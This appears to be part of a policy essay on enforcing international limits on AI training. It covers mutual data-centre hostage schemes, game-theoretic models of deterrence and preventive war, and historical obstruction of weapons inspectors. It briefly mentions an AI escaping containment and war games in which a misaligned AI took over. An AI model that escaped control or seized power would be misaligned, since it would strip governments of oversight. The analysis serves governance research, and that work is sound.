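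These precautions are mainly meant to stop an AI from escaping. They would be weaker against a government that could bribe the guards or bring in its own equipment, and inspectors could detect a violation from the logs only if the logs were accurate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could probably verify AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One method would combine special-purpose monitoring hardware with a jointly trusted data centre that could check sensitive information without revealing it. But MACD needs more than the ability to verify compliance, because inspectors would have to catch a well-prepared cheat within days or even hours.

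Davidson also describes how a violator might prepare. It would undermine the monitoring system, start an intelligence explosion in secret and continually copy out the results. Meanwhile, it would get ready to defend its data centres for as long as possible and to destroy the other side's as soon as anyone detected the explosion. It might disable the locks on its chips in advance, disrupt the responder's military operations and drop troops around its own sites. To make this harder, he suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its data centres and from anywhere near the host country.

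A third power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach. The United States could then destroy only some of Europe's computing power and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. If China and Europe broke the deal together, the United States could not stop them.

A small hidden project might help a violator escape MACD. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that a state with a secret, smarter AI could use it to plan how to move a few per cent of the declared chips out of its rival's reach. The state could then run the AI on those chips and connect it to its robots and drones. A covert run that Plan A considers too small to matter would then have enabled a much larger one.

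### Why the victim might not respond

Davidson worries most that a state able to destroy its rival's data centres would choose not to. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because it knows Russia would retaliate. By the same logic, under MACD China would not destroy American data centres, even if the United States were violating the agreement, because it knows the United States would destroy China's in return.

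If the United States broke the deal, China would face this choice:

| | China destroys American data centres | China joins the race |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres within the rival's reach | Both countries lose them | Both countries keep them |
| American lead in software | Remains, if the weights and research got out | Remains |
| Ratio of Chinese to American computing power | About 1 to 10 | About 1 to 2 |

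The ratios come from Plan A's figures for 2040, when China would have 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%. The computing power each keeps in storage matches the shares before the deal, when China had 8% and the United States 80%. China would hurt its own economy and probably its chances in the race by destroying the data centres.

The same figures make an American threat more believable than a Chinese one. If China broke the deal, the United States could raise its advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1 by destroying both countries' new data centres. MACD might therefore deter China while doing little to deter the United States. If the Chinese government made this calculation before signing, it would probably ask for a different division of the stored chips.

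In the worked game, MACD raises both surviving capacity and the cost of responding, *C*. Suppose *C* rises from 4 to 12 because the responder expects to lose its own data centres. A full-strength response averts harm worth 10, so the responder would do nothing even if *s* were 1. A quiet run would then be worth 10 to the violator, which would not need to strike first.

Destroying data centres might not be enough, either. A violator that kept its chip factories could soon replace the chips, and one that kept its robots could soon rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore confines factories and robots to special economic zones that the rival can easily destroy. By the late 2030s this could put most of each country's physical economy at risk. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against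 destroying most of the economy.

Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be enormous but considers this an advantage. If they were small, governments would threaten destruction in every trade dispute. He wants leaders to use it only against something worse, such as a rival about to gain control of the world. The more an AI project frightened other countries, the less likely anyone would be to attempt the project.

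His argument depends on how likely the responder thinks the worst outcome is. Suppose the responder values its independence at 100, *C* is 12 and *s* is 0.95. Ignoring any gains from racing, the responder should destroy the data centres if it thinks the chance of losing its independence is above about 13% (12/95 = 0.126). As the economy came to depend more on AI, *C* might rise to 40, and the threshold would then be about 42%. MACD could therefore deter an obvious bid for dominance in its early years but fail to deter the same bid later.

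A violator could also try to keep the responder's estimate of the danger low. Kokotajlo imagines a new American president who favours faster AI development at a time when researchers have made real progress on safety. American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are only partly convinced, but they might be "too chicken" to destroy the data centres over a danger that probably won't materialise. The United States would go ahead, expecting them not to strike, and everyone else would have to hope that the companies were right.

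He thinks even this would be better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks. He also expects other countries to respond if they believed the United States meant to use superintelligence to conquer them. These are reasonable points in favour of Plan A as a whole, but in making them he concedes much of Davidson's case against MACD. A government planning to dominate its rivals would have good reason to sound like the well-meaning president in this example.

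Davidson also worries that public support for the slowdown would fade as governments changed. The AI Futures Project has run about ten war games that began with an American and Chinese agreement resembling Plan A. Kokotajlo recalls that in roughly two of them, a new administration abandoned restraint and a misaligned AI eventually took over. In one of those games, the players had limited computing power without making research transparent. A few games are weak evidence of how often this would happen, but they suggest that an agreement has to survive changes of government.

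If the violator destroyed the responder's data centres first, the responder would no longer have to protect them. *C* might then fall back to around 4, and a response would again be worthwhile at any *s* of at least 0.4. An early strike could therefore provoke the retaliation the violator hoped to avoid. Unless the violator was confident of defending its own sites, it would do better to leave the responder's data centres running and remind the responder how much it still had to lose.

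### Unclear alarms and unrelated disputes

A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong, notes that American and Russian radar stations can detect missiles and bombers, and that each country knows the other has them. But governments would have to rely on experts to judge whether a new AI method was about to cause an intelligence explosion, and experts often disagree. A state might wait too long for them to agree, and a violator could count on the delay.

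Kokotajlo agrees that governments might misjudge the danger, and he calls this his team's greatest concern. He argues that any plan to build superintelligence would carry this risk, and that Plan A would at least give regulators more time and information. Rival companies would have an interest in exposing each other's unsafe work, much as opposing lawyers expose weaknesses in each other's arguments. He thinks people who believe regulators would still get it wrong should support a complete shutdown of AI development instead.

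The LessWrong critique also warns that a government could use the hostage data centres in a dispute unrelated to AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain an advantage by destroying both sides' chips. China might also fear that an unstable American president would destroy them on impulse. Each country would be accepting a definite new danger to its economy to protect itself from a danger that is uncertain.

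Kokotajlo's main answer is again that the losses would be large, and no country would lightly sacrifice its own data centres over a tariff. This is persuasive when both sides would lose about the same amount, but less so when one depends much more on AI than the other, or when a war has already begun and leaders are willing to accept heavy losses.

Another complaint is that Plan A has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before they reach the point of destruction. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider the work safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also covers the United States. The critique asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It contrasts this with the World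 Trade Organization, whose procedures are supposed to settle disputes without a contest of power, and doubts that any procedure would suit both governments.

Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He maintains that transparency and MACD would be an improvement even if governments improvised the rest. Governments could still respond to lesser disputes with tariffs, technology controls or diplomatic snubs, such as not inviting the other country to the Olympics.

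A state might impose a smaller penalty by withholding the permission codes from 5% of its rival's chips for a week, then restoring them once inspectors had regained access. This would harm both sides far less than destroying every data centre, so the threat would be easier to believe. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on how the penalised state could respond, or a brief suspension could quickly lead to a complete shutdown.

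### Leaving the decision to a machine

Davidson suggests that, as the stock of chips grew, governments might overcome a responder's reluctance by handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems. These systems would bomb the data centres when they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval, so leaders could not change their minds.

The permission codes protect the response from a first strike because they would lapse if an attack cut the connection. But leaders who discovered a violation while the connection still worked could keep sending the codes to protect their own data centres. An automatic system would take that choice away.

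In the worked game, the responder's cost *C* would then no longer determine whether it responded. A guaranteed response was not enough to deter a strike when *s* was 0.3, but with MACD *s* might be 0.9. A violator that struck first would expect 8 − 18 × 0.9 = −8.2, and a quiet run would be worth −2, so it would do better to comply. Automation would also save the days that leaders might spend deliberating.

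A false alarm would do far more damage than under an agreement that only threatened to restart training. Suppose ten years of the agreement are worth 10 to a country, and it would lose 100 if its data centres were destroyed by mistake. The agreement is worth having only if the chance of such a mistake over the decade is below 10%. If each side had an automatic system that could trigger the destruction of both countries' data centres, each system's chance of a false alarm would have to stay below about 0.5% a year.

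Faster explosions would make even this harder. If an explosion could be over within a day, the systems might have to check for violations every hour. If errors were independent, each check would then need a false alarm rate below about one in 1.7 million. Engineers could not confirm such a rate from experience, because they would have seen few real violations and could not know every trick a violator might try.

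Someone might also cause a false alarm on purpose. A country that depended less on AI than its rival could plant evidence of a violation and let the automatic systems destroy both sides' data centres, while appearing to have done nothing wrong. Designers could require several independent signs of a violation before the system acted, but a real violator could then avoid triggering it by hiding only some of them.

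Governments would also need to trust the system's judgement. A simple rule, such as responding whenever a seal is broken, would be easier to inspect than an advanced AI, but it could not determine whether an unfamiliar training method was dangerous. Plan A gives AI systems the final say over matters as grave as nuclear weapons only around 2040, after researchers are very certain the systems are aligned. Davidson's remedy might be needed years earlier, while both countries were still restricting advanced AI because they did not trust it. It would also be hard to reconcile with the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI.

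Leaders could have a few hours to cancel an automatic response, which would give them a chance to catch an obvious mistake. But after a real violation, they would also have that time to consider what they were about to lose, and a violator might reasonably expect them to cancel.

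## The case for relying less on threats

Threats to sabotage a rival's project, restart one's own training or destroy data centres all depend on a government's willingness to do something dangerous at a bad moment, perhaps just after it has lost some of its forces. Some researchers doubt that governments would carry out any of these threats. They would rather change states' incentives so that a lead in AI is worth less and fewer governments feel driven to seek one.

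### The suicide region

David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) that fear of catastrophe would not stop two states from deploying AGI too early. He reasons that a state that waits will suffer the catastrophe anyway if its rival deploys an unsafe system.

In his model, the first state to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Deploying costs I. With probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research, the system is safe and worth V. The follower then keeps a share S of that value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the system is unsafe, both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are

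leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

V > I/[(1 − 2S)π]

But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. Inside it, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe raises only the upper limit, which widens the region.

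Suppose V is 10, I is 1, D is 20 and S is 0, with an even chance that the system is safe. The leader expects −6 and the follower −10, so each state would rather lead. The suicide region runs from 2 to 22. If D rises to 200, the region extends to 202, but the leader still expects 4 more than the follower.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back survives because its ability to retaliate deters the other side. The loss D falls only on a state that attacks and fails to disarm its enemy, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. Tan argues that the loser of an AGI race has no second strike. If the leader's system is safe, the leader dominates the follower in every field, and if it is unsafe, both are ruined.

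His comparison of leader and follower leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. Both then get 0, which is better than the −6 from deploying first. A state should therefore deploy only if it thinks its rival probably will. In the example, ignoring the chance that both deploy at once, waiting is worth −10 times the probability that the rival deploys, so deploying is better only if that probability is above 60%. With D at 200, the threshold is 96%. A worse catastrophe therefore does encourage restraint, provided each state has some reason to believe that the other is holding back.

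Tan says his model applies to a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. He cites a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that begins earlier, when states can still choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the risk of catastrophe is high enough. Root likewise found that cooperation became possible when he added the accumulating dangers of misuse and misalignment to his games about sabotage.

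A training cap depends heavily on working monitors. While they work, each state might put the chance of a rival's breakout at 10% or 20% and keep waiting. If they all stopped working at once, that estimate could pass 60% within days, and a state that had meant to comply might rush out an unsafe system.

States that trust their own safety work more than their rival's have a further reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If a state thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, following is worth −12 in the example, and deploying becomes the better choice once the rival is 50% likely to deploy. That threshold never exceeds about 83%, however large D is. Tan expects that a limited AI disaster, the "warning shot" that some people hope will make governments more cautious, could speed up such a race.

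He doesn't think monitoring alone is enough. If it shows that a rival is years from AGI, the leader has time to be careful. Near the end of the race, though, it may show a lagging state that it is about to lose, and that state may then deploy whatever it has. He proposes two remedies. The first is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. To match the harm to both states, the deposit would have to be twice D, which he concedes nobody could pay when D is global ruin. The second is a treaty that shares the gains. In the example, the follower's share would have to be about 48% for the leader to wait as long as the two states would jointly want. This remedy works only if the winner's power has limits, because a leader that dominated everyone could refuse to share.

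### Would the winner take everything?

Tan's result depends on S being close to zero. If the follower kept 40% of the value in the example, leading and following would both be worth −8, and neither state would have a reason to go first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an influential version of the winner-takes-all view in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, which an authoritarian state could use to conquer the world.

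*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents five views of the race, written for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In one, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let any state conquer a nuclear power, because the attacker would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons in one blow or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

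A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Better analysis would help the attacker, but the defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and randomise its movements. A state could also get around missile defences by delivering a bomb by torpedo or smuggling it in among other contraband.

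North Korea shows how much protection even a small nuclear arsenal gives. The country has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. He compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can hold out against a stronger opponent.

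This is a good reason to doubt that a nuclear-armed follower would lose everything, though it is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons. Fearon also accepts that a cyberattack by an advanced AI might temporarily disable a country's command networks. He considers this a limited problem because the nuclear weapons would survive. But a responder trying to stop a training run may have only weeks to act.

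Economic dominance is also less certain than winner-takes-all models assume. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats the competition as five races, one of which is managing AI's risks. If damaging AI accidents become common, a country that copes well with them could overtake one that reached the frontier first.

### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

A state that expects to become much weaker than its rival may prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this preventive war, as distinct from pre-emptive war, in which a state strikes because it expects an attack. Preventive war can begin even when both sides know all the facts, because the rising state cannot prove that it will keep its promises once nobody can punish it for breaking them.

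Suppose a declining state now holds assets worth 50. If it attacks, it expects to end up with 40. If it waits and its rival gains dominance, it will be left with 10. When dominance is certain, attacking is plainly better, and the rival's promise to leave it with 50 is worth little without something to back it. When dominance is only possible, waiting is worth

50 − 40 × the chance of dominance

The state should therefore attack only if it puts that chance above 25%. This threshold depends on leaders' beliefs, which may have little to do with AI's actual capabilities. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, stresses the same point in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a government that believes Aschenbrenner may attack. Mueller advises a leading country not to exaggerate the military promise of AGI, though he notes that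 AI companies have a strong incentive to do so when seeking investors.

Mueller also points out that a state that already has AGI might attack to preserve its lead, so the violator of a training cap might be the one to strike.

Leaders who fear decline will start a war only if they also decide that attacking is a good idea. Mueller expects them to keep judging that major war between great powers is not worth the harm it would do them. He worries more about small or deniable attacks, which seem less harmful to the attacker and could escalate. China might also prefer to let American companies make advances first and then copy them, in which case wrecking their work would be a mistake.

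He sorts the ways to prevent such attacks into protecting the target, threatening the attacker and making peace more rewarding. Each interferes with the others. A state can't make its data centres safe from attack and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival, and the weapons it needs to make a threat believable will frighten the state it hopes to calm. Protection has the fewest side effects, since spare capacity and better ways of tracing attacks threaten nobody. But a state must pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. An attacker may even try a well-defended target if the attempt costs almost nothing, as is true of many cyberattacks.

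### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller propose AGI Rideout, a strategy for the United States centered on protection. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The government would help the AI industry survive attacks and disruption, and would develop ways to counter new military uses of AI as rivals introduced them.

In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the strategy, Mueller compares the coming years to taking a boat through rapids, where the current is strong, the crew cannot see far ahead, and much of the task is just getting through. The word "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where it meant the ability to absorb an attack without responding immediately. He and Frelinger have in mind the change from the 1950s, when each superpower feared a disarming surprise attack, to the late 1960s, when both had forces that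 would survive one. Leaders could then take longer to make decisions and could recover from some mistakes.

Mazarr proposes a related strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep up with it and prepare society to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He argues that the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM states would always have to be ready to strike first.

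In the worked game, resilience lowers B, the violator's gain from an unanswered run, because the new model gives the violator less power over others. Resilience can also raise surviving capacity, *s*, most clearly when the responder plans to restart training in its own data centres.

Raising *s* strengthens deterrence, but lowering B has a less certain effect because it may also lower G, the harm that a full-strength response averts. A lead that gives the violator less also does the responder less harm, so the responder may have less reason to carry out its threat. The table keeps the other values from the worked game.

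| Effect of resilience | B | G | Least *s* for a credible response | Least *s* at which a credible response deters a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Halves the violator's gain | 5 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Halves the gain and the harm | 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Cuts both to the cost of a strike | 2 | 2 | No response is credible | A strike never pays |

Deterrence requires *s* to reach both figures. Moderate resilience could therefore make a first strike harder to deter, as in the third row, where the responder must keep 80% of its capacity for its threat to be credible. In the last row, the violator has no reason to strike, but it breaks the cap quietly and the responder lets it. That result is acceptable to Frelinger and Mueller because the responder is unharmed, but it is a failure for people who wanted the cap because they thought the training itself was dangerous.

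It is also unclear how resilient the United States is now. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on seven two-hour games played between June 2025 and April 2026 by people including former federal officials. In the scenario, China stirred up American anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to act, and their diplomatic, economic and cyber options looked inadequate. State and local officials, who might face the campaign first, lacked clear channels to federal agencies. The designers chose a hard case, so the games show where a response might fail but not how often it would.

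### How a leader could bind itself

Patell and Guest address the fear that drives preventive war. If the United States expected to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI, it could try to convince its rivals that it would not use that advantage to destroy them as independent states. Its motive would be its own security, because rivals that felt safer would have less reason to attack.

They examine this with a series of signalling games. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It chooses a costly signal, and its rival then decides whether to launch a preventive war that hurts both. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. The games compare four kinds of signalling cost.

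| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Could it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if the cost exceeds the gain |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | The price of building a base abroad | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of that base | No |
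| Reducible | At once, but with a refund for good behaviour | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if it would forfeit enough |

Sunk costs don't show that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader would accept them too. Suppose a war would leave the leader worse off by 3, and domination would be worth 10 to an aggressive leader. Either type would give up as much as 3 to avoid the war, but the aggressive one would then wait and take its 10. The rival therefore can't learn from the sacrifice which type it faces.

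A leader can instead tie its hands by accepting a penalty for exploiting its advantage. If the penalty were 12, exploiting the advantage would leave even an aggressive leader 2 worse off. Both types would make the promise and keep it, so the rival would not need to know which type it faced. It is hard to find a penalty that large, because a dominant state may care little about its reputation, and a sum that looks enormous today may look trivial after AI has transformed the economy.

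Patell and Guest think the United States could soon take some modest steps. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, and appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action, and the Pentagon could stop hiding AI-derived weapons in its most secret programmes. None of these steps would be enough alone, but several together might reassure a nervous rival.

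Patell and Guest's stronger commitments are speculative. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. This resembles MACD's foreign data centres, but the penalty would be for misusing power rather than for building a forbidden model. American weapons might be designed to fire only in response to an attack, or military systems might shut down automatically if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a loose precedent for automatic penalties, since UN sanctions were to return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and they doubt whether it should.

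They think restraint is hard to demonstrate if rivals are certain that America will dominate, and more promising if rivals have doubts. The earlier example supports this. If the declining state is sure its rival will gain dominance, it needs to be 75% confident in the rival's promise before waiting is as good as attacking. If it thinks dominance is only 50% likely, it needs to be only 50% confident.

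A believable promise of restraint from a rival could reduce cheating by a state that trains in secret mainly because it fears being at that rival's mercy, since the state would gain less from a covert run. The promise would not sway a state that wants to dominate others. Monitoring would still be necessary, because a promise that every American AI will respect sovereignty is worth little if an undeclared model can ignore it. Patell and Guest acknowledge that ruling out secret data centres might require intrusive tracking of computing power.

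### If the danger is loss of control

Supporters of deterrence can answer that resilience and restraint address the wrong danger, because both assume that the violator controls its new model. If a covert run produces an AI that nobody controls, the violator's intentions no longer matter, and its promises don't bind the AI. Spare data centres would not help a country whose whole population was at risk. Fearon says he has no considered view on threats from AI systems acting on their own, so his case against panic doesn't extend to them.

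How much resilience helps depends on the size of the accident. Better cybersecurity, hardened power grids and practised emergency services could contain an AI that damaged some networks. Jackson's argument is about accidents of roughly this kind, which countries survive and learn from. Only prevention helps against a disaster on the scale of Tan's D, and for a hidden training run that means finding and stopping it before the model escapes.

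Fear of losing control also changes the worked game. Suppose the responder believes the covert run has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that would reduce the responder's payoff by 100. Stopping the run then averts an expected loss of 10, so G stays at 10 even if the responder is resilient enough that the violator's lead would do it no other harm. A response is credible at any *s* of at least 0.4. If resilience has also cut B to 2, a quiet run is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 10 = −5.2 to the violator, compared with −2 before. On these assumptions, resilience and threats work better together than either does alone, as long as the responder stops the run rather than restarting its own training.

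In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, comes closest to combining cooperative measures with threats. He wants common safety standards, outside auditing and rewards for compliance, such as early access to the commercial benefits of AI. In extreme cases, he would also have a coalition of compliant states threaten security action. He distinguishes this from a preventive attack because the target would have broken a rule everyone knew beforehand.

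Sceptics can reply that the threat of sabotage may itself make an accident more likely. A government that expects sabotage has reason to hide its project from outside safety experts and to finish quickly. Mazarr would prefer that the United States and China cooperate on dangers they both fear and improve their intelligence about AI systems that might escape control. This approach is more plausible when the violator is a company or a careless agency than when it is a government that has already decided to deceive its partners.

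Chessen (2026) finds in *Maintaining Freedom of Action* that seven broad strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, each depend on assumptions that nobody can yet settle. He advises the United States not to commit too early or too late. That is sensible while governments are still choosing a policy, but it gives a responder little help once a covert run has begun.

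## Would monitors and responders survive a first strike?

In the worked game, deterrence failed when less than about 44% of the responder's capacity survived a strike. Nobody can measure the real figure because no such agreement exists. But governments have expelled inspectors, cut seals and covered cameras several times since the 1990s, and these cases show how soon others noticed and how long they took to act.

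### What a violator would have to disable

| Target | Location | Exposure to a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and on-site devices | The violator's data centres | High. The violator can expel the people and controls the buildings. |
| Satellites | Orbit | Moderate. A major power can jam or destroy them, but many governments and companies own them, and their loss would be obvious. |
| Intelligence sources | Partly inside the violator's government and industry | Unclear. The violator doesn't know who or what they all are. |
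| Communications | Cables, ground stations and relay satellites | High for any one link, lower for a network with several routes. |
| Cyber units, aircraft and missiles | Mostly the responder's territory | High at known bases and headquarters, low for submarines at sea. |
| Switches that stop the violator's chips | The chips and the responder's control centres | Low if the violator only cuts the connection, higher if it can tamper with the chips. |
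| The responder's own data centres, for a restart | The responder's territory | Moderate. The violator knows the addresses, but there are many of them. |

The equipment that reveals most about a training run is also the easiest for the violator to reach. Barnett suggests supplementing the monitoring hardware with resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, but a government can remove all of these on the same day. For military sites that admit no inspectors, he proposes satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and chip supply chain records. These would still be available after an expulsion, but they are less informative, because a picture of a building and its power lines doesn't show what the chips inside are computing.

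Responders can be vulnerable too, even when they belong to a nuclear power. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones, launched from inside Russia, to attack Russian bomber bases. Ukraine said it had hit 34% of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers, though American officials gave a lower figure. Russia's missile submarines were unharmed. A responder whose cyber units worked from two or three well-known buildings would be roughly as vulnerable as the bombers were.

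### How states have obstructed inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. According to a chronology by the Arms Control Association, an American research group, the Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify most of this disarmament.

Iraq obstructed UNSCOM in stages. In June 1996 it turned away an inspection team one day after the Security Council had demanded immediate access, according to the UN's chronology. In November 1997 it expelled UNSCOM's American staff, and the commission withdrew most of the others, according to UN records. On 5 August 1998 Iraq halted most cooperation and demanded an end to the oil embargo, but offered to allow some monitoring on its own terms. On 31 October it stopped the monitoring too. Four days later, according to the UN chronology,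 UNSCOM told the Council that it could no longer give any assurance of Iraq's compliance.

An analyst quoted by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL thought Saddam Hussein hoped to exploit divisions among the other powers. In December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had broken its promise of full cooperation. According to the Acronym Institute, the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. *December 2018 selections* (2018), part of CBW Events' chronology of chemical and biological warfare, records about 600 bombs and more than 425 cruise missiles. The Security Council learned of the attack only after it had begun.

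Inspectors did not return until November 2002. After the American-led invasion in 2003, searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had behaved as if it were hiding an arsenal, and governments that could no longer see inside the country wrongly concluded that it was.

North Korea destroyed evidence in 1994 without expelling inspectors, according to the *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. It unloaded fuel from its Yongbyon reactor so hastily that inspectors could never reconstruct the reactor's history, which might have revealed missing plutonium. Later that year, an agreement with the United States froze activity at the site, and IAEA cameras monitored the freeze.

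In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme, and the consortium supplying the country with fuel oil suspended deliveries. On 12 December North Korea said it would restart Yongbyon. Nine days later it cut seals at the reactor, according to the IAEA (2002). It then opened the pond holding some 8,000 spent fuel rods and, by 24 December, had disrupted monitoring at two more plants. Two inspectors lived at the site, so the agency learned of this almost immediately. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that the inspectors had found the cameras covered and turned away, and quoted experts who thought North Korea could extract plutonium within weeks.

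North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December 2002. In January it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February, and in April the Council expressed its "concern". The Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

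Inspectors came back in 2007 under a new deal. On 14 April 2009 North Korea told them to leave, and they were gone two days later (IAEA 2009). North Korea conducted its second nuclear test on 25 May.

Iran obstructed its monitors more selectively. In June 2022, when the IAEA's board censured it over unexplained traces of uranium, Iran removed 27 cameras. Dawn's *Iran’s removal of cameras may deal ‘fatal blow’ to nuclear talks* reported that about 40 remained. Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants, but the missing cameras had monitored the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. According to USIP's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow*, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that within three or four weeks the IAEA would lose its "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that lets inspectors say nothing has gone missing.

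Iran did not restore the cameras, and in September 2025 the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* concluded that the agency could never recover the missing record of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. A gap in the records of AI chips could do similar damage. Inspectors who regained access might account for every chip but still not know what the chips had computed in the meantime or who had copied the results.

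The larger break in inspections came in June 2025, when Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July, but the strikes, which were an attempt at enforcement, had already ended the inspections.

Before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. The agency can no longer say where the material is. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) adds that Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant the next day, and a year later the agency still didn't know exactly where it was.

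Commercial satellite images became the main substitute for inspections. In February 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. On 28 October Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). That finding is useful, but it reveals little about work in places nobody is watching.

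Diplomacy has not brought the inspectors back. Iran signed an agreement on new procedures in Cairo in September 2025 but ended it ten weeks later. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported in November. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, but Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any action by the Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

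### Alarm or delay?

Obstruction raised the alarm in every case and usually bought time as well.

| Obstruction | When others knew | Next UN sanctions or military attack |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, October 1998 | Same day | 46 days later |
| North Korea, December 2002 | Within about a day | 3 years and 10 months later |
| North Korea, April 2009 | Same day | 59 days later, after a nuclear test |
| Iran, June 2022 | Within a day | About 3 years later |
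| Iran, July 2025 | Same day | Just under 3 months later |

A response after 46 days would leave time to act against a 180-day covert training run, but one after three years would be too late. The quickest response was against Iraq, which was far weaker than the countries that bombed it. A major AI power would be harder to attack and might have a veto in the Security Council, as the United States and China do.

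The delays arose because governments disagreed about what the obstruction meant and what to do about it, not because they failed to notice it. In the worked game, detection after a strike was 90% likely, which seems reasonable as the chance that others notice an open strike. But the game also assumed that detection would let the responder know exactly what had happened, whereas an empty camera mount in Iran showed only that Iran had removed a camera.

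These cases probably make obstruction look easier to notice than it is. In all five, the government acted openly, and in most it announced what it was doing. A government that secretly falsified its monitors' readings and was never caught would not appear in the table.

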